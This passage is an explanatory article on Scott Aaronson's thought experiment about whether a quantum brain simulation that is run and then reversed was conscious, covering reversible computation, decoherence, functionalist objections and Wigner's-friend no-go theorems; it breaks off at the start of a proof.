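# Aaronson's puzzle: would a brain simulation that is run and then reversed have been conscious?

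## The question and the computing behind it

Aaronson's puzzle is a thought experiment about consciousness and quantum computing. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit holds one or the other. Suppose such a computer simulates a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. The operator then runs the simulation backwards, step by step, until the memory is exactly as it was at the start and no trace of the simulated thinking survives anywhere. Did the simulated brain experience anything? Nobody can run this experiment today. The puzzle draws on the philosophy of mind, where people disagree about which physical systems have experiences, and on the foundations of quantum mechanics, where "no trace anywhere" has an exact meaning and measurable effects.

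Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, put the question to a workshop at IBM's Watson Research Center in August 2014 and posted the text of his talk on his blog on 25 August. In that text, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, he imagines running a quantum subroutine that simulates your brain. The subroutine applies a unitary transformation U, the kind of reversible change that an isolated system undergoes in quantum mechanics. U leaves unwanted intermediate data in the memory, so he applies U⁻¹ to undo it. Does your simulated brain have the same thoughts and feelings a second time while U⁻¹ runs? If not, the thoughts presumably occurred only once, while U ran. If so, is the second experience the same as the first, or does it differ because it runs backwards in time? Or were there no experiences at any point, since U⁻¹U is just "a convoluted implementation of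 the identity function", the function that returns its input unchanged?

Aaronson then explored the last answer, without endorsing it, because consciousness may require a physical irreversibility that such a machine lacks.

Aaronson had asked nearly the same question a year earlier in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a long essay mainly about free will and whether anyone could predict a brain. The essay discusses Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which one observer treats another as a quantum system to manipulate and reverse. To confirm that the friend was in a combination of two mental states, the outside observer would undo the transformation U that produced the combination, and would repeat the cycle many times to gather statistics. Aaronson asks whether the friend would "experience time running backwards" during the undoing, whether the inverse would feel different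 from U, or whether the friend would live through all the runs at once. He already calls it a plausible speculation that the friend experiences nothing. His later talk added the remark about the identity function and a much more mundane reason for reversing the computation, which is housekeeping.

Others came close to this puzzle before Aaronson. In *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, the physicists Davenport and Olum (2010) described an interference experiment with a reversed brain simulation in one path. In his essay, Aaronson also credits David Deutsch with pointing out in 1985 that experiments like Wigner's friend might distinguish between rival interpretations of quantum mechanics.

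### How a computation can run backwards

Most of what an ordinary computer does cannot be undone from its results. The AND operation, for example, takes two bits and gives 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 1 shows that both inputs were 1, but an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. As *Rethinking Quantum Circuits* (2026) points out, AND is deterministic but still irreversible. In a reversible computation, no two earlier states lead to the same later one, so every step has an inverse.

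The standard repair for AND is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three bits. It leaves the first two alone and flips the third if both of them are 1:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c ⊕ ab)

Here ab is a AND b, and ⊕ means "flip if the other bit is 1". If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as a AND b, and both inputs are unchanged. A second Toffoli gate gives c ⊕ ab ⊕ ab, which is c again, so the gate is its own inverse. *Advancing Quantum Computing with Formal Methods* (2024) uses this as its basic example of uncomputing, which means running a reversible computation backwards so that intermediate results return to their blank starting values.

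Any ordinary circuit can take this form, but doing so requires extra memory. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives a gate-by-gate construction in which each AND, OR and duplication of a bit needs its own workspace qubit. When the circuit finishes, it leaves unneeded values alongside the answer. A brain simulation with trillions of logical steps would leave trillions of them.

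*Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) solved the problem of what to do with them. It started from Rolf Landauer's argument that a computer that erases a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joule. A computer could avoid releasing this heat by keeping a full history of its steps, but this only postpones the release, because the history must eventually be erased to reuse the space.

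Bennett noticed that the history is far from random. The machine that wrote it can also unwrite it, by running in reverse. Done naively, this turns the answer back into the original input as well, which makes the whole exercise pointless. So the machine first copies the answer onto a separate blank tape. Bennett worked this out for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with three tapes:

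| Moment | Working tape | History tape | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | input | blank | blank |
| After the forward run | output | history | blank |
| After the copy | output | history | output |
| After the backward run | input | blank | output |

The copying step destroys no information, because writing onto a tape known to be blank is reversible. The procedure takes roughly twice as many steps as the irreversible original and needs a lot of temporary storage for the history. To save storage on long jobs, Bennett proposed cutting the work into segments and retracing each one before starting the next. A brain simulation built this way would run forwards and backwards many times while simulating one afternoon of thought, so the question of what the backward stretches are like would arise in its ordinary operation.

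### Why a quantum computer has to clean up

An ordinary computer can overwrite leftover intermediate results without affecting the answer, but on a quantum computer they can ruin the answer even if nobody touches them again.

The reason lies in how quantum mechanics computes probabilities. A quantum state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each configuration in which a measurement could find the system, and the probability of that result is the squared size of the amplitude. A state that combines several alternatives is a superposition. Amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), and when two routes lead to the same outcome, their amplitudes add before the squaring. Aaronson (2018), in *Introduction to Quantum Information Science*, gives the example of a photon that can reach a certain spot through either of two slits, with amplitude ½ through one and −½ through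 the other. The photon arrives with probability ¼ if only one slit is open, but never arrives if both are open, because the amplitudes cancel. This effect is called interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it.

Two qubits are enough to see how a leftover interferes with interference. Take one qubit in the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The Hadamard gate, a standard one-qubit operation, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Acting on the superposition, it produces

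½(|0⟩ + |1⟩) + ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩) = |0⟩

The two contributions to |1⟩ cancel, and a measurement gives 0 every time.

Now bring in a second qubit, set to |0⟩. Before the Hadamard gate, apply a controlled-NOT gate (CNOT), which flips the second qubit if the first is 1. The second qubit now holds a copy of the first one's value, and the pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. This is an entangled state, meaning that neither qubit has a definite state of its own apart from the other. The Hadamard gate on the first qubit then gives

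½(|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)

The first qubit is 1 in two of the four terms, |10⟩ and −|11⟩. These have opposite signs, as before, but they now differ in the second qubit, so they are different outcomes and cannot cancel. Each of the four terms has probability ¼, so the first qubit comes out as 0 only half the time. This happens even though nothing acted on the second qubit after the CNOT and no one measured it.

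Finally, a second CNOT, applied before the Hadamard gate, undoes the first. The state returns to (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, and the second qubit is blank again. The interference therefore returns, and the Hadamard gate gives 0 every time.

While it held the copy, the second qubit was a record, meaning a physical trace from which one could work out what happened, in this case whether the first qubit was 0 or 1. In the lecture notes *PHYS771 Lecture 10*, Aaronson observes that applying a CNOT into a qubit and then ignoring that qubit is mathematically equivalent to a measurement by some third party. The record does not have to be legible. In *Basic Concepts and their Interpretation*, Zeh (2003) makes the condition for losing interference purely physical. The surroundings must carry off complete information about which alternative occurred, but they may carry it off as noise. Decoherence is this loss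 of observable interference through traces left in the surroundings. In the example, one gate reverses it. A warm object continually sheds such traces into the air and into passing light, and gathering them all up again is far harder. Decoherence is irreversible if its traces can never be gathered up again, and much of what follows depends on whether "never" means that nobody will do it or that nobody could.

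A large subroutine behaves like the second qubit. If it runs on a superposition of many inputs, its leftovers differ from one input to the next, so they form a record of the input and stop the branches of the computation from interfering. To allow interference, the leftovers must be uncomputed. *Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits* (2026) defines uncomputation as disentangling a helper qubit from the rest and restoring its original state. Uncomputation is routine engineering, and according to *MBUndo* (Yang and Yuan, 2026), the conventional method executes as many gates as the computation it undoes and accounts for up to half the resources needed to run a typical quantum circuit.

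A quantum computer can now clear its workspace with less computation than running everything in reverse would take. It measures a leftover qubit in such a way that the result is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the data were, so the result reveals nothing about the data. If the result is 0, the clean-up of that qubit is complete. If it is 1, some branches have acquired a minus sign, which further gates remove. Yang and Yuan automate this for arbitrary circuits. A brain simulation that cleared its workspace this way would not need to retrace every step of its thinking, so there would be less basis for the idea of a second, backwards experience. Aaronson's version of the puzzle, however, assumes the full reverse computation, U⁻¹.

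Cleaning up also erases the subject's memories. Aaronson opened the 2014 talk with a story from the physicist John Preskill, in which people in the far future ask an intelligent quantum computer what it felt like to factor a huge number and whether it split into many copies. The computer replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember. Aaronson stated the underlying rule in the 2013 essay: "Without the destruction of memories, we can't get interference."

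### Deleting, reversing, and reversing after a copy

In everyday speech all of these "erase" a simulation, and intuitions about one of them slide easily onto another.

Suppose first that the operator deletes the simulation's memory by resetting every bit to 0. By Landauer's argument, the machine must give off heat. The minimum is tiny, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joule for a terabyte at room temperature, but this heat carries away the information that distinguishes one past from another. That information is now in the motion of molecules and the pattern of outgoing radiation. No one will ever read it there, but it is still a record in the physicist's sense. In the workshop discussion, Aaronson stressed that burning the books and silencing the witnesses falls far short of erasing all records of an event, since the air, the soil and the light leaving the Earth would still bear its marks. Removing those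 marks would require running the physical history of the whole region backwards. An ordinary laptop does not do this when it steps a program back to its starting point, because its transistors give off heat in both directions and the room does not return to its earlier state.

Complete reversal means that the machine applies U and then U⁻¹ while nothing leaks out. Afterwards the memory is back in its initial state, and the simulation has had no lasting effect on its surroundings. The operator may still remember starting the machine, and anyone with the program and the starting data can calculate what it would do, but none of this knowledge is an effect of the simulated thoughts. In the essay, Aaronson makes this point about the subject of such an experiment. The subject may well have something in memory at the end, but an outsider could have predicted it, at least probabilistically, before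 the experiment began, and it cannot depend in any way on what the middle of the experiment was like.

In Bennett's full method, the operator asks the simulated brain a yes-or-no question, copies the one-bit answer into a blank qubit, and only then applies U⁻¹. If the answer was definite, everything except that bit returns to its starting state, though the clean-up is slightly imperfect if the subroutine sometimes errs. If the simulation ran on a superposition of inputs and gave "yes" in some branches and "no" in others, the copied bit acts like the second qubit in the worked example. It blocks interference between the "yes" branches and the "no" branches, while branches that agree on the answer can still interfere. In both cases, the simulated brain's decision has an effect that remains after the reversal.

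The talk slightly conflates these last two procedures. The argument that nothing was experienced, because U⁻¹U is the identity function, applies only when the operator copies nothing out. But the stated reason for uncomputing, to clear away garbage so that branches can interfere, comes from algorithms that keep an answer, and a subroutine that returned none would be useless in the way Bennett described. If the operator copies out an answer before reversing the computation, the whole sequence is no longer the identity. Anyone who argues from the identity function alone that there was no experience must say whether one surviving bit is enough to bring the experience back.

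## Aaronson's answer: no consciousness without irreversible decoherence

In 2014, Aaronson explored the idea that to be conscious, a system must "participate fully in the Arrow of Time". By this he means that it must produce irreversible decoherence as an intrinsic part of its operation, continually amplifying microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records that anyone could copy. The simulated brain already fails this physical condition while U is running, before the reversal, so this answer does not depend on the identity function.

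Aaronson offers irreversible decoherence only as a necessary condition for consciousness. A commenter under the blog post, wolfgang, asked whether a single photon escaping from a quantum computer would make the machine conscious. Aaronson replied that decoherence could not be enough by itself, since single qubits decohere, and that one photon carries away too little information to matter. A conscious system would also have to perform the right sort of complex computation, and he does not claim to know what sort that is.

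Aaronson's condition is meant only to separate the systems that could be conscious from those that could not, and he says he does not know whether it is correct. It does not explain why anything is conscious. He does not think that the brain is a quantum computer or that consciousness causes decoherence, though both claims are easy to mistake for his. He sees no evidence that the brain processes information in anything but a classical way, and decoherence happens trillions of times a second in stars and asteroids, where nobody is present.

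Aaronson admits that he has no a priori argument for this condition that he finds convincing. He argues instead that it would dissolve many puzzles facing functionalism, the view that a mind is a matter of the right causal or computational organisation, whatever it is made of. Suppose a company offers to email a complete description of your brain to Mars, build a copy there and painlessly kill the original. If your consciousness depends on microscopic details that no scan can capture, you should not accept, because the email would omit them. Quantum teleportation could move the exact state of your brain, but it destroys the original, so there are never two candidates for being you. The condition also rules out consciousness in a brain simulation run on encrypted data, a giant lookup table of a person's responses, and the "Vaidman brain", which answers a question although the quantum computer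 has barely run it.

Another commenter, CS, distrusted this way of arguing and objected to declaring one hard case impossible while leaving an equally hard one unresolved. Many of the same puzzles arise for beings that do meet the condition. You could be unsure whether you are a brain in a vat even if no such brain were an exact copy of you, and a surgeon can divide a mind, or something close to it, by cutting the connection between the two halves of a brain. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because the fact that a condition conveniently removes some puzzles is weak evidence about which systems feel anything.

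### Why the reversed simulation fails

In the original puzzle, the simulation can be reversed exactly only if no information about the computation leaks out. But real qubits constantly pick up errors, so a computation as long as a brain simulation would need quantum error correction. This spreads each qubit of data over many physical qubits, so that a stray photon interacting with a few of them carries off no information about the data. The simulated brain therefore never decoheres, and Aaronson concludes that, by his criterion, it was not conscious. This applies to both the forward and backward runs, so the question of whether their experiences would be alike does not arise.

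The word "intrinsic" matters because an error-corrected quantum computer does produce a great deal of irreversible decoherence. It repeatedly measures which errors have occurred and gets rid of the results as heat, but those results contain information only about the errors and nothing about what the simulated brain was thinking.

The one bit that survives Bennett's procedure should be far too little to meet Aaronson's criterion, by the reasoning he applied to wolfgang's photon. He does not say how much would be enough. Daniel Freeman, another commenter on the post, suggested treating the criterion as a scale instead of a sharp cutoff, with a simulation counting for more as its coupling to the outside world grows. Aaronson called this a very fair reaction.

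### Why heat is not enough

Outside a quantum laboratory, almost everything decoheres irreversibly, even a stapler. One commenter asked whether the condition was therefore vacuous. Aaronson answered that the irreversible amplification must also not be cleanly separable from what the system does. In ordinary cases, this further requirement, more than decoherence itself, determines which systems are ruled out.

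A laptop fails this requirement. It gives off heat, but the voltages in its transistors do not depend on the microscopic details. Anyone who reads those voltages can build a second machine that behaves identically, without harming the first. Aaronson says that such a system has a clean digital abstraction layer, meaning a description that an outside observer could obtain without destroying the system and use to predict its behaviour very accurately, given its surroundings. Quantum uncertainty may enter the description only as random noise with known statistics. A Geiger counter also has such a layer. Two counters pointed at identical sources will click at different moments, but the clicks have the same statistics, which anyone can calculate.

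On Aaronson's criterion, a perfectly reversible quantum simulation of a brain would not be conscious, because it leaves no records. A simulation on a conventional computer leaves many records, but it would not be conscious either, whether or not anyone ever runs it backwards, because someone could copy it and predict its behavior.

Aaronson says it is an open question whether living brains have a clean digital abstraction layer. Neurons fire and synapses change on a scale where quantum coherence is very unlikely to matter. But molecular events constantly affect them, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard model of how a neuron fires, often treat these events as random noise. The noise might not matter, or the exact state of a few sodium channels might sometimes determine whether a neuron fires and, through a chain of such events, what a person decides. In that case, an accurate enough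 copy would need data that nobody could extract without destroying the brain. Aaronson says he would change his mind and concede to the functionalists if tiny robots could scan a brain harmlessly and the copy then predicted the original superbly, apart from differences due to quantum randomness. It is much harder to show that brains have no clean digital abstraction layer.

The requirement applies equally to flesh and silicon. If brains turned out to lack the layer, engineers could in principle build computers with parts that microscopic accidents disturb in the same way, and Aaronson accepts that these computers might be conscious. No factory could make two that were exactly alike.

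### "Untorture"

An ugly consequence of the view is that torturing a machine would be fine, even if it pleaded eloquently for its life, as long as it was not irreversibly amplifying microscopic events. Aaronson replies by asking what killing or torturing such a machine would amount to. The owner of a classical program can restore it from a backup. The operator of a quantum computer can apply the inverse of the transformation that "killed" the simulated person, and can "untorture" a victim by uncomputing the torture. On this view, only acts against irreversible systems have irreversible moral consequences.

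This argument is more persuasive about death than about pain. Death is bad largely because it is permanent, and an exact reversal removes that permanence. Pain is bad while it lasts. If a patient wakes during an operation and a drug later erases the memory, the patient was still in agony. Aaronson could agree, since the patient's body and the operating theatre would keep traces of it. But the example shows that pain can matter without lasting consequences for the sufferer, so being able to undo the consequences does not settle whether the pain occurred. Settling that takes a separate premise, which Aaronson calls a speculative leap. He suggests that if one system can copy, predict and rewind another, perhaps it should not regard the other as conscious at all. He knows that this may look like deriving a fact from a moral judgement. He answers that questions about which beings are conscious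 may belong with questions about what to value, even though they are phrased as questions of fact.

Resuna, another commenter, thought it cowardly to say that terror is real only if there is evidence of it. Aaronson answered with the example of a supernova that destroys the Earth. No alien will ever recover any sign of human history, but faint photons carry traces of it outward, and he counts everything that happened on Earth as having really happened. He says suffering is unreal only where physical law rules out any evidence of it, as when it occurs in one branch of an interference experiment and that branch then merges completely with the other.

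That deals with forgotten victims, but it does not fit the rest of his view. Torturing a brain emulation on a laptop heats the room, which leaves the kind of trace that he says makes suffering count. Yet he denies that the emulation is conscious, because someone could copy it. Resuna's complaint still applies to this case, which people are more likely to face.

In a later talk, *Can computers become conscious?* (2016), Aaronson says he feels largely at peace with the moral implications. In his view, murder destroys something that nobody can replace, while deleting five of ten copies of an AI program seems to him at most like assault. He would still not delete the last copy. That caution is sensible, but it suggests he would put little weight on the criterion if a life might depend on it.

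### Bringing back Schrödinger's cat

Aaronson's best-developed argument concerns Schrödinger's cat, which a quantum event puts into a superposition of |Alive⟩ and |Dead⟩. Physicists like to joke that no ethics board would approve the experiment. Aaronson claims that it involves no cruelty at all. To prove that the cat was in a superposition, and not simply alive or dead without anyone knowing which, an experimenter must be able to tell apart

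|ψ⟩ = (|Alive⟩ + |Dead⟩)/√2 and |φ⟩ = (|Alive⟩ − |Dead⟩)/√2

Suppose the experimenter makes the cat's live and dead branches interfere by applying a transformation V to the live branch and another, W, to the dead branch, which brings both to a common state. Then W followed by V⁻¹ takes the dead cat to the common state and from there to the living cat. Aaronson asks in what sense the cat was ever dead if the experimenter can do that.

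Six years later Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020), in *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*, proved a general version, which holds however the experimenter detects the superposition. Suppose a circuit A sets one qubit to 0 when given |ψ⟩ and to 1 when given |φ⟩, leaving the other qubits in some state g or h. The living cat is (|ψ⟩ + |φ⟩)/√2 and the dead one is (|ψ⟩ − |φ⟩)/√2, so they differ only by a sign. Run A, flip the sign of the branch in which the qubit is 1, and run A backwards:

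|Alive⟩ → (|0⟩|g⟩ + |1⟩|h⟩)/√2 → (|0⟩|g⟩ − |1⟩|h⟩)/√2 → |Dead⟩

The same steps turn |Dead⟩ into |Alive⟩. They use two runs of the detector and one extra gate, so detecting the superposition cannot be much easier than reviving the cat. Yakir Aharonov and Daniel Rohrlich had earlier pointed out the weaker result that the measurement would let someone revive the cat with probability ½. *Unitary Complexity and the Uhlmann Transformation Problem* (2023) describes the 2020 theorem as the proof of a folklore observation.

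Conversely, a circuit that swaps two states can be used to detect interference between them, with one exception. A circuit that turns state x into y, but y into minus x, may not help detect interference, and for some pairs of states a circuit without the minus sign must be exponentially larger. This exception doesn't matter for cats, because a live cat is easy to tell from a dead one, so the experimenter can correct the sign whenever the cat is alive. Aaronson and colleagues show that the theorem also covers imperfect detectors and swaps. If a detector accepts |ψ⟩ more often than |φ⟩ by a margin Δ, it yields a swap with average amplitude Δ, and such a swap yields a detector with the same margin.

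We can learn little about experience from this theorem. In it, |Alive⟩ and |Dead⟩ each specify the exact state of every atom, and "reviving" means turning one such state into another. Killing and reviving are therefore equally hard in the theorem, although killing is much easier in practice because a cat's atoms can make up a dead cat in far more ways than a living one. The theorem also measures difficulty by the number of gates. It can be used to show that a superposition is hopelessly hard to detect, and so that decoherence is irreversible for every practical purpose, but the criterion for consciousness requires decoherence that nobody could ever undo. Aaronson and colleagues note that anyone who could detect Wigner's friend in a superposition could also swap the friend's mental states. But counting gates cannot settle whether the friend was conscious in those states, or whether the cat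 felt the poison before the experimenter reversed its death.

### An unconscious machine that talks about consciousness

A commenter signing as N raised what may be the most serious objection to the criterion. A neuron-by-neuron digital simulation of someone fascinated by consciousness would have a clean digital abstraction layer, so by the criterion it would be unconscious. But if asked, it would say that it is conscious and describe what it is like to see red, because the person would have said so. A system with no experiences would then contain all the causes of such talk. It seems to follow that the person's own reasons for talking about consciousness have nothing to do with being conscious.

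Mitchell Porter, also in the comments, called this a fallacy. He compared it to a smoke machine, which can make a building look as if it is on fire, though in a real fire, the fire still causes the smoke. The comparison would work better if the simulation produced its words by an unrelated method, but it reproduces, step by step, the neural events that led the person to speak. If the microscopic events missing from the simulation helped cause the person's speech, leaving them out should change the simulation's words.

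Aaronson grants that the emulation would discuss its consciousness as eloquently, or as confusedly, as the original. But anyone could run a second copy with the same questions and the same random numbers, get exactly the same answers, and trace through the code how each one came about. He thinks that after enough of this, people would find the emulation no more conscious than a book. Dan Haffey replied that a book contains words about consciousness because a conscious person put them there, whereas the emulation's internal structure generates them the same way the person's brain does. Haffey seems to have the stronger argument, because N had asked what causes the emulation to talk about consciousness, and Aaronson predicts only what observers would come to believe.

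Haffey proposed a test. Simulate the whole development of a brain, or several, in surroundings that teach language but never mention consciousness, and see whether they come up with the idea. Aaronson called it the toughest question so far and added a comparison. One population of AIs would believe themselves to be humans with organic brains. The other would know what they were and could experiment with copying themselves. He described three possible outcomes:

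- Neither population takes any interest in why there is experience at all. This would be evidence that whatever makes humans hard to copy also changes how they behave.
- Both populations take an interest and say much the same range of things as human philosophers. Aaronson concedes that this would severely weaken the idea of a fundamental difference between them and us.
- The AIs that believe themselves human write books about consciousness like ours, while those that know they can be copied come to hold almost unrecognisably different opinions. He thinks this the most likely, though he is not sure how the opinions would differ.

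If the last prediction came true, Aaronson would conclude that human theorising about consciousness is a reasonable response to not knowing that one can be copied. But by his criterion the AIs that believe they are human are unconscious, and they write the books anyway. N's point survives, because a false belief about copying drives the talk in this scenario. Haffey thought that if both populations talked as we do, this would refute the theory outright, unless human language is too bound up with consciousness for anyone to run a clean test. Aaronson's account of how he would react to proof that aliens could copy and rewind him is also awkward for his prediction. He says he would still feel like a unique locus of consciousness, much as before, but would trust the feeling far less.

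### From decoherence to copying

Aaronson later made the proposal more specific, but did not define it formally. In the 2016 talk, a reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, he says that a conscious being must amplify microscopic details that nothing has measured or recorded since the very early universe. He goes back that far because anyone who knew the full quantum state of your past, at any stage, could in principle predict and clone you. He gives no threshold for how much amplification a mind needs, but he derives from this requirement that Wigner's friend experiences nothing during the experiment, which he had called a plausible speculation in 2013.

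Aaronson also tries to connect the two strands here. He argues that coherence requires isolation, which seems incompatible with sensitive dependence on microscopic details. Even if that is true of brains, it does not hold in general. By the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. So nobody can copy a quantum computer that starts with qubits in an unknown state, but its operator can still reverse it exactly.

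The distinction matters because Aaronson has since put more emphasis on copying. In an interview with Cerullo, *Scott Aaronson On The Relevance Of Quantum Mechanics To Brain Preservation*, he recast the issue as whether future technology could separate a brain into a digital layer that could be copied and thermal noise that could be ignored. He said he had no idea whether unpredictability in principle is necessary for consciousness, only that a theory without that requirement has many more puzzles to solve. *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, from February 2024, suggested that what looks like noise in neurons might be connected to personal identity and "conceivably even consciousness". Aaronson based this on the no-cloning theorem and did not repeat the demand for irreversible decoherence.

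That August, in the comments under *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!*, Aaronson endorsed a reader's summary that made no-cloning his way of distinguishing brains from AI. He added that any digital computation can be made reversible by backing up its earlier state and returning to it, but that the question is wide open for biological processes. Restoring a backup leaves the first run's heat behind, so it is not the complete reversal of the original puzzle. On this later emphasis, the case against a digital emulation is that someone could copy it, and reversing it adds nothing to that case. Aaronson still needs the 2014 claim about decoherence to say that a reversed quantum simulation felt nothing even when nobody could have copied it.

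## The case that the reversed simulation was conscious

A functionalist can accept all the physics in Aaronson's proposal and still conclude that the simulated brain had experiences. Functionalists start from the premise that experience supervenes on a system's organisation, so two systems with the same organisation cannot differ in what they experience. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) grant this premise in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. How finely the organisation must be described remains an open question, and they distinguish five levels: outward behaviour, the computation behind it, the causal structure of the parts that carry out the computation, the living body, and the body together with its surroundings.

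Suppose that consciousness depends on the computation. While U runs, the simulated brain goes through the same sequence of states as the original brain, and each state causes the next in the same way. For example, a pain in the knee leads to a decision to sit down. On this view, this is enough for somebody to have felt the pain. Running U⁻¹ afterwards erases the memory of the pain, but the pain still happened, just as a patient who woke during an operation was still in agony even though a drug erased the memory.

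A complete reversal also removes every other trace of the pain. The functionalist has to hold that this makes no difference. On this view, the pain consisted in what went on inside the simulated brain, including its effects on other thoughts, and all of that happened while U ran. The heat and light that escape from an ordinary brain are further effects that play no part in its thinking.

The argument is weaker at a finer level of description. Someone who thinks that the causal structure of the hardware matters might deny that a quantum computer could feel anything, however well it simulated a brain. But this objection would apply equally to a simulation that was never reversed, so it doesn't support the idea that the reversal makes the difference.

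Functionalists, unlike behaviourists, care about the steps between input and output, so the fact that U⁻¹U is the identity function doesn't settle the question for them, because it describes only how the output relates to the input. Someone who walks to the shop and back has still been to the shop. A compiler could delete U and U⁻¹ because they cancel, and the functionalist would agree that the resulting program, which does nothing, contains no thoughts. But if the machine carries out the gates, its memory holds a brain state full of new memories at the halfway point, and an operator who stopped it there could question the simulated person about them.

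### What happens during the backward run

Toffoli and CNOT gates are their own inverses. If the simulation consists of these gates, the hardware performs the same operations in the backward run, in the opposite order, and the memory passes back through the same states. When the memory returns to its noon state, the simulated brain remembers the morning but not the afternoon, although the machine has just passed back through the afternoon. The subject could not report anything odd during the backward run, because every state in it also occurred in the forward run. Aaronson asked whether the experience happens again and whether it would differ, but did not work through the answers.

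Functionalists have a good reason to say that the backward run contains no experience. They define mental states by their causes and effects: roughly, pain is the state that injury produces and that makes a person pull away. In the backward run, pulling away leads to the pain, which leads to the injury, and the conclusion of an argument leads to its premises. The backward run is also fragile. The forward run responds sensibly when the operator changes its input, say by showing the simulated person a different picture. But if the operator flips a bit in the middle of the backward run, the machine will generally reach no sensible earlier brain state and will leave garbage in workspace that should be blank, so it is hard to describe the backward run as perceiving or reasoning. This answer assumes that causation has a direction. Someone who thinks causation is only lawful dependence could object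 that in a reversible machine the dependence runs both ways.

Suppose instead that what a person experiences at each moment depends only on the state of the brain at that moment, including its memories. Then the backward run contains the same moments as the forward run. Each still seems to follow from the past the person remembers, and the order in which the machine produces them does not matter. Whether this amounts to a second experience depends on how one counts duplicates. Aaronson raises this problem by asking whether a computer that runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote, to guard against errors, creates three consciousnesses. If it does, the backward run repeats the experience, and Aaronson's "untorture" would inflict the torture a second time.

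If duplicates do not count separately, the backward run adds no suffering, so uncomputing the torture is harmless. But running the torture forwards again, even a million more times, would then be harmless too, which few people would accept.

The remaining possibility is that the subject experiences time in reverse. This would require experience to get its direction from the physical order of events rather than from memory. The subject would have the last thought first, while remembering at every moment that the thoughts came in the usual order. This experience would differ from the forward one, so the problem of duplicates would not arise. But the subject could never notice the difference, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence that experience runs in reverse.

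For a functionalist, the best of these answers seems to be that the backward run has no experience, because it lacks the causal roles that support the case for consciousness in the forward run. None of the four answers gives a reason to doubt that the forward run was conscious.

### Deutsch's reversible observer

Some physicists have designed experiments on the assumption that a reversible machine can observe something and have thoughts about it. Deutsch described the first in 1985, and Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, quote and criticise it. A thinking machine measures a qubit that is in a superposition of 0 and 1. It then writes a certificate saying that it has one, and only one, of the two values in mind, but not which one. Finally, an operator undoes the measurement:

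(|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)|certificate⟩/√2 → (|0⟩ + |1⟩)|ready⟩|certificate⟩/√2

The certificate survives because its text is the same in both branches and so carries no information that could block interference. A further measurement on the qubit then shows interference, which requires both values. Deutsch concluded that the observer would have to infer that more than one copy of itself had existed and that the copies had since merged. He thought only Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome occurs in its own branch of reality, could explain this.

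Wiseman and colleagues accept the mathematics but think the certificate is worthless as evidence. It has to be identical, down to the last atom, whether the machine saw 0 or 1, so nothing specific to either thought can have affected it. The machine might as well press a button that prints the text. This is slightly too strong, since a circuit could print the certificate only when the machine's memory is no longer blank, and the certificate would then depend on a measurement having happened. But a handful of qubits can do the same, so the certificate shows at most that the machine stored some information, not that it contemplated anything.

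### A friend whose thoughts are sometimes reversed

Wiseman and colleagues dispense with the certificate. They build on Bong and colleagues (2019), in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, who combined Wigner's friend with the kind of test that John Bell devised for entangled particles. In the new version the friend is Quall-E, a human-level AI program on a quantum computer. Quall-E receives one of two entangled qubits, and a distant experimenter, Bob, receives the other. Each run has three parts:

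- Quall-E observes whether its qubit is 0 or 1, thinks about the result, and sends a message about it to another experimenter, Alice.
- Alice makes a random choice, too late to affect what Quall-E thought. Either she reads the message and records the result, or she sends it back unread and has the computer run in reverse until Quall-E is in its earlier state. In the second case she then measures the qubit herself, in a different way.
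- Bob makes a random choice between two measurements of his own qubit and records the result.

The observation, thought and message should take about a second, as they would for a person, and undoing them takes another second. Bob has to be about a light-second away, roughly the distance to the Moon, so that no signal can pass between the two sides in time. Quall-E counts as having communicated its thought once it has sent the message, even if nobody reads it. Unlike in Aaronson's puzzle, the reversal does not have to be perfect. Bong and colleagues violated one of their inequalities in a photon experiment despite about 20% noise.

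Wiseman and colleagues prove that the following six assumptions cannot all be true. For each assumption, they also name an approach to quantum mechanics that rejects it.

| Assumption | Content | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A random choice is uncorrelated with any relevant event that a signal from it could not reach | Hidden-variable theorists, such as followers of David Bohm |
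| Physical Supervenience | Every thought depends on physical events in a bounded region, such as a brain | Supporters of a version of many worlds with non-physical minds |
| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are absolutely real, and not just real relative to a branch or an observer | Everett and other "relativists" |
| Friendliness | If a system displays cognitive ability at least equal to mine, it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine | Supporters of spontaneous collapse, in which superpositions collapse at random |
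| Human-Level AI | A digital computer can run a human-level AI | Penrose |
| Universal Quantum Computing | Very large, very fast quantum computers are physically possible | Those who think that consciousness collapses superpositions |

The argument relies mainly on Ego Absolutism and Friendliness for its claims about the mind. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) explains how they combine: if my thoughts are absolutely real and the friend's are as real as mine, then the friend's are absolutely real too.

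The proof is short. Write each result as +1 or −1. Let A₁ be the result in Quall-E's message, A₂ the result of Alice's own measurement after a reversal, and B₁ and B₂ the results of Bob's two measurements. Angle brackets stand for averages over many runs. The assumptions imply that

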